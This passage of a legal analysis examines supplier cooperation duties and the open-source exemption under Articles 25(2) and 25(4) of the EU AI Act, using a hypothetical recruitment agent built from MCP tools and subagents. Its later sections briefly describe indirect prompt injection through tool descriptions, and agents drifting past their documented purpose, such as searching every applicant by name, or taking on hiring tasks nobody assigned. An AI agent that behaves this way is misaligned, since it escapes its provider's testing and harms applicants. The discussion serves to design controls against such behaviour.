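Schnurr leaves open whether web services that an agent calls can be exempt. He points out that being free to use does not by itself qualify them for the open-source exemption, because they typically have no open-source licence. He also gives a strong reason for covering them, which is that search results directly influence what an agent does.

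How much they influence it depends on the task. In the AI Act Service Desk's examples, a system that checks a professional qualification against an official register and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is exempt. A system that combines records with online information to flag applicants as risky is high-risk. The recruitment company's agent would be closer to the second example if it searched for applicants by name and passed the results to the ranking subagent. The order in which the search engine listed pages could then determine whether the agent found an old news story about someone else with the same name.

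In either case, the recruitment company has chosen the search service, registered for access and accepted its terms. On the wording of Article 25(4), the search company therefore supplies a service that the agent uses. A website that the agent opens during a search fits that wording much less well, because the recruitment company never selected it.

#### Cloud hosts

A cloud host that offers other companies' models is an intermediary supplier in Schnurr's terms, and it may add its own tools that change a model's output. Meyers and colleagues argue that the Act "barely" addresses such platforms, although they could be pivotal for sharing information about risks. Paragraph 4 is still wide enough to include them, because it applies to a party that "supplies" an AI model and does not require that party to have developed it.

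If a host only rents out the servers the agent runs on, the agent still uses that service, and the recruitment company will need some facts about security and log storage. The host could argue that a general computing service is no more part of the agent than the electricity supply is. That argument is weaker if the host stores the agent's logs or controls who can read them.

#### Tools that the deployer connects

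Suppose an employer connects a background-check service to the recruitment agent through MCP. The recruitment company has no contract with that service and may not know about it. Paragraph 4 does not specify whose use counts, so a literal reading could include the service. However, recital 88 refers to inputs that the *provider* incorporates. The European Commission's draft also notes that a high-risk system must meet the requirements when its provider places it on the market. A provider could not have signed agreements by then for tools its customers had not yet chosen.

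Paragraph 4 therefore probably does not cover the service as far as the recruitment company is concerned. The answer would change if the company listed the service in its own menu of connections or recommended it in the instructions, because that would make the service part of its product.

The employer's choice could also change who the provider is. If the background checks affect how the agent assesses applicants, and the recruitment company did not plan for this in its conformity assessment, the employer may have made a substantial modification under Article 25(1)(b). The employer would then become the provider, the background-check company would be its supplier, and the recruitment company would have to cooperate with the employer under Article 25(2).

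### Why subagents are harder

A subagent usually has a provider in the Act's sense because it is normally an AI system, whereas a calendar server with no AI in it does not. The subagent's vendor may already have duties under the Act, and the way the recruitment company uses the subagent can shift some of them. Those duties depend largely on what the vendor sold the subagent to do.

The ranking firm sells its subagent for ranking candidates, so it must meet the high-risk requirements for that product. It must also help the recruitment company under paragraph 4. As the provider of a high-risk system, it needs agreements with its own suppliers. But its tests of the subagent will not be enough for the whole agent. Schnurr notes that interactions between subagents can create behaviour and risks that differ from those of the individual models.

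A company that puts its name on another's high-risk system becomes that system's provider under Article 25(1)(a). If the recruitment company only names its own larger agent, it has arguably not rebranded the subagent inside. The case for treating the company as the subagent's provider is much stronger if it sells the ranking function as a feature with its own trademark.

Other vendors sell subagents for minor tasks, such as checking certificates, and rely on the exemption in Article 6(3). They are still suppliers under paragraph 4 if the recruitment agent uses their products. According to recital 22 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system, and national authorities should be able to request it. The recruitment company could therefore ask for this assessment, which should already exist. The company would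 have to read it carefully, because an assessment of a certificate checker working alone may not hold once the checker's results affect a ranking.

#### General-purpose agents put to work in recruitment

The most difficult case is a subagent that its vendor did not design for any particular job. Meyers and colleagues explain that an AI system is general-purpose if the general-purpose model inside it enables it to serve a variety of purposes. Suppose the recruitment company licenses such an agent and instructs it to score CVs. Article 25(1)(c) covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The recruitment company, already the provider of the whole pipeline, would therefore also become the provider of the subagent.

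The vendor would stop being the provider of "that specific AI system". For a hosted agent with thousands of customers, that phrase can only sensibly mean the agent as the recruitment company uses it, so the vendor would remain the provider for everyone else.

Under the European Commission's draft, this rule may apply less often than it seems. Article 25(1)(c) covers only a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". The draft treats a general-purpose agent marketed for almost any use as high-risk from the outset unless its vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. Without that exclusion, the vendor would already be the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer that used the agent for hiring would normally be only a deployer.

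The law firm DLA Piper (2026) instead starts from the premise that users of multi-purpose tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT define the intended purpose themselves. It argues that they may therefore take on a provider's obligations if they choose a high-risk use. That premise is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines the intended purpose as the use the *provider* specifies. DLA Piper's conclusion could still be right if "classified" refers to the vendor's own decision about its product, not to the classification the law requires. The guidelines on Article 25 will need to settle this, because it determines whether the vendor or the customer has to make the agent comply.

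### How Article 25(2) compares with Article 25(4)

Article 25(2) requires the initial provider to help a company that takes over as provider under Article 25(1). This duty resembles the one in Article 25(4) but differs in several ways that affect subagents.

| | Article 25(2) | Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | A third party supplies something that a high-risk system uses or integrates |
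| Who owes the help | The initial provider of the AI system | The third-party supplier, through an agreement that both sides must make |
| Who receives it | The new provider | The provider of the high-risk system |
| What the help includes | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | Similar help plus "capabilities", all measured against the generally acknowledged state of the art |
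| Written agreement | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Change in July 2026 | A list of three specific items | The addition of "AI model" to the kinds of supply |
| Effect of ruling out high-risk use | No duty, if the initial provider did so clearly | No equivalent rule in the text |

The three items in paragraph 2, which apply "where relevant", are technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations in Article 16, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For the repurposed agent, the vendor might have to disclose that the agent often misreads career breaks, and give the recruitment company a test account to run sample CVs.

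A vendor that never intended its agent for high-risk use may not have detailed enough documentation. Paragraph 2 requires the vendor to make documentation available, but it is unclear whether the vendor must create documents it does not have. The duty to inform the new provider about known failures is easier to meet because it covers only what the vendor already knows.

The exclusion applies if the initial provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This makes sense for a general-purpose agent, but little sense for the ranking firm, whose subagent is already high-risk. If the recruitment company took over as provider by rebranding that subagent, the firm could hardly use the exclusion to avoid cooperating.

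Combined with the Commission's draft, the exclusion would also mean that the cooperation duty applies to few general-purpose agents. A vendor that clearly rules out turning its agent into a high-risk system has no duties under paragraph 2. A vendor that markets its agent for everything without excluding high-risk uses may already be the provider of a high-risk system, so a change of purpose would not trigger the paragraph. The duty would mainly affect vendors in between. For example, it would apply if a company sold an agent only for answering customer emails, without mentioning high-risk uses, and a customer then adapted it to assess job applicants.

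### Can both paragraphs apply to one subagent?

Nothing in the text prevents paragraphs 2 and 4 from both applying. If the recruitment company turned the email agent into a CV scorer and called it from its orchestrator, paragraph 2 would apply because the company had changed the agent's purpose. Paragraph 4 would also apply because the vendor would be supplying an AI system that a high-risk system uses. Schnurr seems to accept some overlap. He describes a high-risk system built on a general-purpose one as a case for paragraph 4, and adds that paragraph 2 "also" requires cooperation if a deployer moves a general-purpose system into a high-risk field. Meyers and colleagues also cite recital 85, under which providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with providers of high-risk ones.

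One can reasonably argue that paragraphs 2 and 4 should not both apply to the same vendor. Paragraph 2 describes a handover, in which one company replaces another as the party responsible for a system. A company that writes its own orchestrator and calls five outside products has created a new system, and the vendor of one part looks more like an ordinary supplier. Applying both paragraphs could also leave the exclusion in paragraph 2 with almost no effect, because a vendor that had clearly ruled out high-risk use would avoid the duty in paragraph 2 but face a similar one under paragraph 4.

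The better approach is probably to look at what the company has done with the subagent. If it asks a general summarising agent to summarise a job description, it has not changed that agent's purpose, and only paragraph 4 applies. If it writes instructions that make the agent score applicants, both paragraphs fit. The European Commission's draft does not resolve this, because it treats connected systems as one only "for the purpose of high-risk classification" and does not specify who must cooperate with whom.

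Where both duties apply, one agreement can cover them, starting with the three items in paragraph 2. Under paragraph 2, the vendor must cooperate even without an agreement, so the recruitment company could still demand the documentation, information about known failures and test access if the vendor refused to sign.

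## Does the open-source exemption cover published tool servers and subagents?

Some suppliers that meet the coverage test still need no agreement, because Article 25(4) exempts much open-source software. If the recruitment company downloads an open-source tool server and runs it itself, the server's developers have no obligations to it under Article 25(4). The exemption probably does not cover a company that runs the same code as a paid service, and it does not cover general-purpose AI models. It is less clear whether it covers subagents, because it does not mention AI systems.

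### Who is exempt, and under which licences

Article 25(4) exempts "third parties making accessible to the public tools, services, processes, or components" "under a free and open-source licence", according to the current wording on the AI Act Service Desk. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

Posting code in a repository that anyone can open makes it accessible to the public, but emailing it to one customer under an open-source licence does not. Read literally, the exemption covers the third party itself, so a vendor could publish one small library and avoid the duty for everything else it sells. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page supports a narrower reading, because the recital relieves developers only for the items they publish under an open-source licence.

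Article 25(4) does not define an open-source licence, but *Recital 102*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes one that lets users "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the software, including modified versions. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet that description, but a licence that bans commercial use does not seem to. Public code with no licence does not meet it either. GitHub (2015) describes such code as shown to others but not shared with them.

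Licences written for AI, such as Llama's and the OpenRAIL family, are less certain to qualify because they restrict some uses. A tool can also depend on material with a different licence. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) examined 12,180 GitHub repositories, 3,988 language models and 708 datasets, and found licence conflicts in 52% of the supply chains. A provider relying on the exemption should therefore check the licences of the material a tool depends on as well as the tool's own.

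### What counts as charging for open-source software

Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, AI components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. Article 25(4) itself does not mention price. Monetising includes selling technical support or other related services, and using personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting code in an open repository does not count as monetising it.

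Sales between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, do not remove the exception. Both parties have to be that small, so a two-person developer could not rely on this rule when selling to a larger recruitment company.

It is unclear whether a developer that offers a paid support plan loses the exemption for users who never buy it. The recital's wording suggests it might, which would affect many company-backed projects. A better approach is to look at what each provider receives, since Article 25(4) concerns the relationship between one provider and one supplier. The recruitment company's free download would then stay exempt even if another customer pays for support.

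### Four ways to supply a tool or model

| What the recruitment company uses | Is the supplier exempt? |
|---|---|
| Open-source tool server that it downloads and runs | Yes, for the code |
| The same code, run by its author as a paid service | Probably not |
| Free hosted service with closed code | No |
| Open-weight general-purpose model | No |

The exemption covers downloaded code but not necessarily everything the code connects to. *Open Source vs Commercial MCP Servers* (Marquez, 2026) gives the example of the payment company Stripe, whose tool server is free under the MIT licence but useless without a Stripe account. This arrangement is common. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites a study of 116 official MCP servers, 89% of which relied wholly or partly on an existing web interface. If a downloaded calendar server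 forwards every request to a calendar company, that company still supplies a service and needs an agreement.

An author who charges for hosting open-source code has a weaker claim to the exemption than one who only publishes it, even though the exemption lists "services". The licence gives customers rights over the code but no access to the author's machines, so they cannot confirm which version is running or what it logs. Recital 103 also counts against the author because the service has a price. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lets users install open-source servers for free and charges for hosting them. When Glama hosts another author's server, Glama would be the supplier of the hosted service, and an author who earns nothing from it should keep the exemption.

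An author who hosts open code for free has a stronger claim to the exemption, since it is hard to see what else an open-source "service" could be. The claim would weaken if the author used applicants' data to develop other products, which recital 103 treats as a form of monetising.

Glama also lists 16,184 hosted connectors as free to use. Schnurr's point that a web service is not open source just because it is free applies to these connectors too. If the recruitment company cannot read, change or copy the code, the supplier is not exempt.

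**Open-weight models.** A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights (the numbers that training produces) needs an agreement with the recruitment company even if the company downloads them for free. The recitals do not explain why. One likely reason is that a company can use the weights to run and test the model but can learn little from them about its training data. Elsewhere, the Act is also only partly lenient towards open models. According to *Recital 104*, they get exceptions to transparency requirements unless they pose a systemic risk.

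Those exceptions make Article 25(4) more important. Article 53(2) exempts developers of qualifying open models from preparing the documentation that other model developers must give to companies building on their models. Article 25(4) may therefore be a high-risk provider's only basis under the Act for requesting that information. But it is difficult to see how Article 25(4) would work when thousands of companies download a model without contacting its developer, since a standard licence rarely promises any help with compliance.

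### Is an open-source subagent exempt?

The duty in Article 25(4) covers third parties that supply an "AI system", which a subagent normally is, but the exemption omits that term. One could argue that the omission is deliberate, especially since the legislators amended the paragraph in July 2026 without adding the term.

The best counterargument is that a subagent is also a component. The exemption excludes general-purpose models from a list that otherwise mentions no models, which makes sense only if a model can be a component. Recital 103 also describes open-source AI components as software and data "of an AI system", and a subagent that the company builds into its agent is part of that agent's software. By the same reasoning, the exemption should cover the developer of a small open model that only scores CVs, although the duty now lists AI models separately.

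One weakness of the counterargument is that the legislators would hardly have needed to list AI systems in the duty if every AI system used inside another were a component. The counterargument is also less convincing for a subagent that runs on its developer's servers, because the company uses the subagent but does not build it into its own system.

Article 2(12) offers another route. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists it alongside Article 25(4) as one of the Act's open-source exemptions. It takes AI systems released under free and open-source licences out of the Act, with exceptions for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. The result depends on what the subagent does:

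- **A subagent that summarises job descriptions** would usually be outside the Act. One could still argue that Article 25(4) regulates supply to the recruitment agent, which is inside the Act, and that it binds suppliers of tools that are not AI systems at all. But the developer of an open-source subagent would then be worse off than the developer of an open-source calendar server, which is hard to reconcile with recital 89.
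- **A subagent that chats with applicants** is probably subject to Article 50, under which people must know that they are dealing with AI. Article 2(12) would not help its developer, who would have to rely on the component argument.
- **A subagent that ranks applicants** is high-risk if its developer places it on the market for that purpose. A software firm that publishes one to attract customers therefore cannot use Article 2(12). A volunteer might, because placing on the market requires a commercial activity. The Act does not make clear whether the volunteer would lose that protection once the recruitment company sold a high-risk agent with the subagent inside.

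The component argument seems strong enough to exempt the developer of a downloaded subagent, but a provider should not depend on it for a subagent that ranks people. Even if the argument succeeds, the developer is exempt only from the duty to make an agreement. A developer that is the provider of a high-risk ranking system would still have to meet the Act's requirements for that system.

### How many tool servers are open source?

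No study seems to have measured how many public MCP servers have a licence that meets the Act's description. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest figure. It catalogued 21,097 listings from nine registries and counted 17,919 (85%) as open source. Glama's own undated count lists 82,574 open-source servers alongside its hosted connectors. Marquez reports on the MCPFind directory's own blog that the "overwhelming majority" of 4,945 servers in the directory use MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, but gives no percentage.

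Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, collected the details of all 24,135 servers listed in the official MCP registry on 22 August 2026. About half (49.7%) were available only as hosted services and 43.6% only as packages to install. Hosted-only servers had been the smaller group less than six weeks earlier. Some of them may run open code, but the exemption is least certain for hosted services, so a high share of open-source projects does not mean that most tools in use are exempt.

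### How well do developers maintain them?

Maintenance of published tools varies widely. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers 124,267 unique projects with accessible source code from 17 marketplaces. Developers had updated 48% of projects offering at least one tool with no equivalent elsewhere in the previous 90 days, compared with 39% of projects whose tools all had alternatives. For 18 tools that send email through Gmail, the latest update was between 15 and 480 days old. An old update gives a provider little assurance that someone will fix the next fault, although a small tool may need few changes.

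Many projects also have few users or contributors. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) found 78,302 candidate server projects through directories, package registries and code search, and warns that some may not be real servers. Only 13,966 were on GitHub with at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub more broadly and found 148,919 repositories related to MCP, including software other than servers. After they removed empty and inactive ones, 33,319 had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes, and only 3,703 had all three.

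Afsar also tested whether published servers work. He drew 400 at random from 7,258 active servers on npm, a large public package registry, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of these, 49% responded correctly, 37.5% failed to start and 13% needed credentials. Because he tried each server only once, any temporary fault counted as a failure. He did not test hosted servers or servers from other package registries.

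*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older study, gives a more encouraging picture of the projects that people do maintain. It examined 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from the official collection and the rest from GitHub. The servers averaged 5.5 code changes a week, against 2.5 for traditional open-source software. But the median project had two contributors, and automated checks found serious bugs in 14.4% of the servers. A provider that picks an active project may still depend on one or two people who have no obligation to continue.

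### What the provider has to do itself

The exemption does not reduce the provider's own duties, so the recruitment company has to obtain the evidence about exempt developers' software itself.

To check the document parser, the agent's provider could first read the code to find out what happens when a file is damaged or has an unusual layout. It could then run the parser on varied CVs and check the output against the originals for missing pages or dates. It would record the results and the exact version tested in the agent's technical documentation.

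The company also needs to stop that version from changing without its knowledge. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of 18 each. Glama's example setup command names a package but no version number, so a company that copied it could start running a new release it had never tested. The company should specify the version, test each update before adopting it and keep its own copy of the code. With that copy, it can repair the parser itself if the developers abandon the project, as the open-source licence allows.

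Developers may have done some of this work already. Recital 89 encourages them to publish model cards and data sheets, which describe how a model or dataset was made and what its limits are. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* describes many of the documentation practices behind the Act as already common in open source. If the documents are missing, the company can offer to pay a maintainer to write them. Payment might end the exemption for that work, but the two sides could then specify the help in a contract.

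### Does the exemption leave a gap?

The main argument for the exemption is that open-source developers often cannot know who uses their code, and many earn nothing from it. If each high-risk provider could demand an agreement, a maintainer with a popular parser might face hundreds of requests and decide to stop publishing. The provider, which profits from the finished product, is better placed to pay for testing. It can also read the code, which gives it more information than it would have about a closed product.

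However, an applicant suffers the same harm when a parser drops a page of their CV, whether or not the parser was free. The developers may know about a fault that would take the company months to find, and Article 25(4) does not require them to disclose it. The provider's duty to test does not fully make up for the lack of that information.

For an ordinary tool such as the parser, the gap seems acceptable, since the provider can answer most of its questions by reading the code and testing carefully. The gap is more serious for an open-source ranking subagent or a small scoring model, because reading the code reveals little about how either will treat different applicants. The legislators could have narrowed the gap without requiring full agreements, for example by asking exempt developers to publish the serious faults they know about. Article 25(2) now requires something similar of companies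 when others turn their AI systems into high-risk ones.

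## How far does the duty reach up the supply chain and to tools chosen while the agent runs?

The recruitment company can list its own suppliers, but it may not know who supplies them. For example, the firm behind the ranking subagent might run it on another company's model and train it on CVs from a data broker. A fault in the model or the CVs could change who gets an interview, yet the recruitment company has no contract with either business. An agent can also call a web service whose owner doesn't know that the answer will feed into a hiring decision.

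Article 25(4) does not specify how far up the supply chain the duty reaches. The CERRE paper by Schnurr gives the fullest analysis and compares two designs. In one, the provider makes a separate agreement with every supplier at every level. In the other, each company deals only with the next one in the chain, and information passes down the chain to the provider.

### Separate agreements or a chain?

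The wording of paragraph 4 favours separate agreements because it names only two parties, the provider of the high-risk system and the third party that supplies something used or integrated in it. The recruitment agent arguably uses the ranking firm's model every time the subagent scores a CV, regardless of who sold the model to whom. Paragraph 4 also creates no duty between a supplier and its own suppliers. Schnurr accepts that, on its face, the paragraph would require a model's developer to inform the provider of the high-risk system but not the company in between.

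In practice, a provider cannot sign an agreement with a company it cannot identify. Suppose the recruitment company could identify them all, and has four direct suppliers that need agreements, each relying on five others. It would have to make 24 agreements to cover every company. If each company signed only with its direct suppliers, the recruitment company would make four agreements, and each supplier would sign with five companies it already buys from.

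The main textual argument for a chain is recital 88's phrase "incorporated by the provider". The recruitment company incorporated the ranking subagent, but the ranking firm incorporated the model, so on Schnurr's reading the recruitment company's agreements might not have to include the model's developer. The verb "supplies" may also support a chain, since a company normally supplies something to a customer, and the customer here could be the provider. Neither argument is conclusive, because a recital cannot remove a duty that an article imposes, and paragraph 4 does not name the customer.

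Schnurr's practical argument is stronger. Each company knows its own suppliers best, can react when one of them changes, and has commercial reasons to keep its customers informed. But he concedes that Article 25(4) says almost nothing about suppliers further up the chain. A company in the middle would have to secure its suppliers' help through its own contracts, and he wants official guidance on which requirements it should pass on to them and how.

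The ranking firm is in a better position than most companies in the middle of the supply chain because, as the provider of a high-risk system, it can rely on Article 25(4) against its own suppliers. The vendor of a subagent that only checks certificates and is exempt from the high-risk rules has no such right. If the developer of its model ignores its questions, the vendor has no answers to pass on to its customers.

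### Does the duty require a direct contract?

Schnurr also recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider "concerning that system". He argues that companies would otherwise have to help with uses they neither anticipated nor knew about. A narrow duty would also suit large sellers of digital services such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies gave CERRE's project support or input, but CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper's content.

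The words "concerning that system" could exclude many suppliers that have a direct contract. The web-search service sells access to every customer on the same terms, which don't mention hiring. On a strict view, its contract concerns search queries and not the recruitment agent, so it would owe no help. The ranking firm sells a tool for ranking candidates, so it would clearly owe help. The calendar company's duty might depend on whether anyone had told it about the agent, which would give suppliers a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

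One argument against Schnurr's condition is that Article 25(4) does not contain it, and the legislators did not add it when they amended the paragraph in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. MLex had reported that parliamentary officials wanted to tighten duties along the value chain, which makes an unwritten limit harder to infer. The condition would also make the duty depend on how a supplier sells its product. A developer that sold its model through its own website would have to help the provider, but if it sold the same model through a cloud host, only the host would have to help.

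A chain can also lose information at each step. Suppose women's scores fall after an update to the model behind the ranking subagent. The recruitment company asks the ranking firm, the firm asks its cloud host, and the host asks the model's developer. Each company has to understand the question well enough to pass it on, and each may hold back part of the answer to protect its business. The developer knows what changed but may not know that the question is about CVs, and the recruitment company cannot ask it a follow-up question.

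Schnurr recognises some of these weaknesses. He warns that contracts may not resolve every problem when one party has much more power or information than the other, and that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident. He accepts that in some cases the authorities may need mechanisms beyond contracts.

As written, paragraph 4 seems wide enough to cover upstream suppliers, and the direct-contract condition is a proposal to narrow it. Even so, an authority is unlikely to start with a company that could not have known where its product would end up, because negligence and intention affect the size of a fine. Direct suppliers have less excuse for not providing information. Paragraph 4 refers to "necessary" information, not information the supplier already has, so the ranking firm should at least have to ask its model's developer for the facts the recruitment company needs.

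The recruitment company could rely on a chain of agreements for most of its pipeline and seek a direct agreement with any upstream supplier that strongly affects the results. The obvious candidate is the developer of the general-purpose model that the company buys through a cloud host.

### Can a supplier opt out by forbidding high-risk use?

A supplier that wants to avoid this duty could forbid customers to use its product in high-risk systems. A clear statement to that effect can release a company from Article 25(2), but paragraph 4 has no equivalent exclusion, and the legislators did not add one when they amended both provisions in 2026. A supplier therefore probably cannot exempt itself from paragraph 4 by its own declaration.

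Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to avoid the duty by clearly banning high-risk use in their terms. He relies on proportionality and on the freedom to conduct a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. On this view, a company should be free to stay out of a heavily regulated market. He would treat the ban as evidence that the supplier has no contract concerning a high-risk system. His argument therefore depends on reading paragraph 4 as requiring a direct contract concerning such a system. If the paragraph covers any supplier whose product a high-risk system uses, the ban doesn't affect whether the duty applies.

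Schnurr is more cautious about the law as it stands. In a companion paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), he finds it unclear whether a company that has validly ruled out high-risk use under paragraph 2 could still owe help under paragraph 4, and he asks the AI Office to settle the point.

In related advice, Nannini and colleagues suggest that companies running general-purpose agent platforms either exclude uses such as employment, both by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. They warn that a company that does neither may at least owe assistance under Article 25(4). This implies that an exclusion backed by technical controls would help, but they do not explain how, given the wording of paragraph 4.

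Even Schnurr would not let a supplier rely on a ban on high-risk use if the supplier has a contract concerning the high-risk system and its own conduct or the circumstances show that it knew of the use and accepted it. For example, if the calendar company's terms forbid high-risk use but its sales team advertises interview scheduling to recruiters, the terms should not protect it.

The case is harder if the calendar company first learns about the agent when the recruitment company asks for an Article 25(4) agreement. If the calendar company continues to take payment after that request, it will struggle to deny that it accepted the use. If it closes the account, it acts consistently with its terms, and the recruitment company loses its calendar. A provider therefore has good reason to ask for the agreement before it builds a tool into its agent.

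A ban matters to the provider even if it has no effect on the supplier's duty under the Act. If the recruitment company used the tool anyway, it would breach its contract, and the supplier might be entitled to cut off its access. The company should get the supplier's written permission or choose another tool.

### How an approved tool can change

A tool can change even if the provider has an agreement with a known supplier. An MCP server sends its list of tools each time an agent connects, so the list in January may differ from the one the provider tested in October.

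Suppose the calendar server offers one tool for finding free times and another for booking them. The calendar company then adds a third tool, described as useful before any meeting, that looks up a guest's public profile. The next time the agent connects, the model may select the new tool and use the profile when writing about the applicant. The agent would then be using personal information that its provider never tested it with, even though nobody at the recruitment company had changed any code.

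A new description can change what the agent does even if the tool stays the same. If the calendar company added advice to offer senior guests the earliest times, the agent might start booking experienced applicants first. An attacker who gained control of the server could do much worse. Nannini and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text inside retrieved content redirects an agent. A supplier can also change the software behind a tool without changing its name or description, and the provider would then see no difference in the list.

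An agreement can deal with all of these changes by requiring the supplier to give notice of them. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send some information unprompted, particularly about updates, because the provider may not know to ask.

### Tools that the agent finds for itself

An agent can also search a public registry for a tool and connect to it during a job. Suppose the recruitment agent cannot verify a Portuguese nursing certificate with its usual tools, so it finds a server that can check it. It sends the applicant's name and receives an answer within seconds. The recruitment company and the server's owner have never heard of each other, so they cannot have made a written agreement before the call. Schnurr concludes that the requirement appears infeasible for relationships that arise only while a system is running.

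On his approach, the server's owner would owe no help, because it has no contract concerning the recruitment agent. On a literal reading, the provider would be in breach from the first call, because the agent has used a third party's service without the required agreement. Standard terms that the agent accepted automatically would solve this only if they specified the necessary help. On either reading, the recruitment company remains responsible for the agent's accuracy and security but has no evidence from the supplier to support its documentation. The safest course is to prevent a high-risk agent from calling any tool that its provider has not approved.

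#### How to enforce a list of approved tools

A list of approved tools is reliable only if the program code enforces it. Nannini and colleagues make this point about permissions in general. A model may ignore an instruction not to delete files, so the instruction is not a security control, and the interface available to the model should leave out the delete function. In the recruitment agent, the orchestrator would withhold the descriptions of unapproved tools from the model and refuse any call to those tools.

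The provider also needs to fix the versions of the tools it approves. This is straightforward for a package it runs itself. For a hosted server, the recruitment company could store each approved tool's name, description and input specification, and have the orchestrator compare them with what the server sends each time it connects. If anything differed, the agent would stop using the tool until someone had checked it. This would catch the new profile tool and the advice about senior guests, but not a change in how a tool works if those details stayed the same. The company would therefore also need notice of such changes from the supplier, or regular tests with known answers.

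These controls make an agent less useful, because one that can call only a dozen tested tools will sometimes fail where an unrestricted agent would succeed. In recruitment the loss seems acceptable, since the agent can pass the nursing certificate to a person.

A registry could reduce the loss by listing only servers whose owners had accepted standard obligations towards any provider whose high-risk system later connected. An agreement might then exist before the first call, even if the two companies had never been in contact, but the provider would still have to test the tools.

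#### When a general assistant finds a high-risk tool

An agent might also take on a high-risk task that nobody gave it. For example, a manager might ask an ordinary AI office assistant to "deal with the applications", and the assistant might find and call a tool that scores CVs. Schnurr points out that such an agent can contribute to a high-risk purpose even if no company deployed it for one. He considers Article 25(1)(c), the rule on changes of purpose, poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. Until guidance settles who the provider is, the scoring tool's vendor cannot know whether it needs an agreement or with whom.

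### When does a new or changed tool require a new assessment?

A provider can add tools after it starts selling its agent, but it may have to repeat the conformity assessment, the pre-sale check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Recruitment providers normally carry out this assessment themselves. A provider must repeat it after a substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, because the modified system is legally new.

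Schnurr includes external tools, new data sources and revised system prompts among the changes that may affect compliance, but he does not treat any of them as automatically a substantial modification. He suggests that official guidance should consider whether a change creates new or greater risks, or significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. Adding a second calendar server that does the same job as the first would probably not be a substantial modification, but adding a tool that fed applicants' social media posts into the ranking probably would be, unless the provider had planned for it.

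The provider has some control over the outcome, because it decides what the first assessment covers. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice that affects who bears the burden of reassessment later. The recruitment company could assess its agent for use with any calendar server that only finds and books times, and specify the tests that each new server must pass. It could not sensibly declare that the agent may use any tool, because it would then have foreseen new tools in a general sense without assessing their risks.

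For the recruitment agent, the likely results are as follows.

| Change after the first assessment | Could an agreement already cover it? | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent selects a different tool from the tested list | Yes | No new assessment |
| The recruitment company adds an equivalent calendar server | Yes, if the parties sign before release | No new assessment if the server passes the planned tests |
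| The calendar company adds the profile tool | Yes, if it must give notice | Block the tool; reassess before using it if profiles could affect the ranking |
| The ranking firm replaces its model | Yes, if it must give notice | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| The agent finds an unknown server | Not normally | Block the call |

In a new assessment, a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect, according to the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules that Schnurr cites. In a pipeline, however, it can be hard to tell which aspects are unaffected.

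He illustrates the problem with a hospital that connects AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates the risk of an operation, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about the patient afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its vendor had planned for the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification of that system. But the alarm system may now perform worse, because it receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on.

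The same could happen in recruitment. If the ranking firm recalibrated its scores so that an applicant who used to get 80 now got 70, an orchestrator that shortlisted everyone above 75 would choose different people. Even if the update were an improvement, the recruitment company would need to know about it in advance to adjust the threshold and retest the whole agent.

Small updates can also add up to a substantial change. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to check for this, although he acknowledges the extra burden. Such reassessments seem well suited to agents with several suppliers, since each supplier sees only its own updates.

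### Behavioural drift

An agent's behaviour can also change while its list of tools stays the same. Nannini and colleagues do not regard selecting tools from a documented catalogue as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour and assessed its risks. They are stricter about an agent that keeps learning by updating its model's weights. If the provider did not foresee and test that learning, any resulting change in behaviour may be a substantial modification.

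They consider "emergent behavioral drift" the hardest case. An agent may discover unexpected ways of using its tools, combine them to do things outside its documented purpose, or build up a memory across sessions that gradually changes how it works. A list of approved tools would not prevent this. For example, the recruitment company might test web search only for checking certificates and later find that the agent has been searching for every applicant by name before booking an interview.

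Drift is hard to fit into the Act's definition of substantial modification because it has no clear starting point. Nannini and colleagues explain that this concept comes from EU product law, and that the Blue Guide's test for software was designed for separate updates. A provider can compare an agent before and after an update, but may be unable to tell gradual drift from normal variation between runs.

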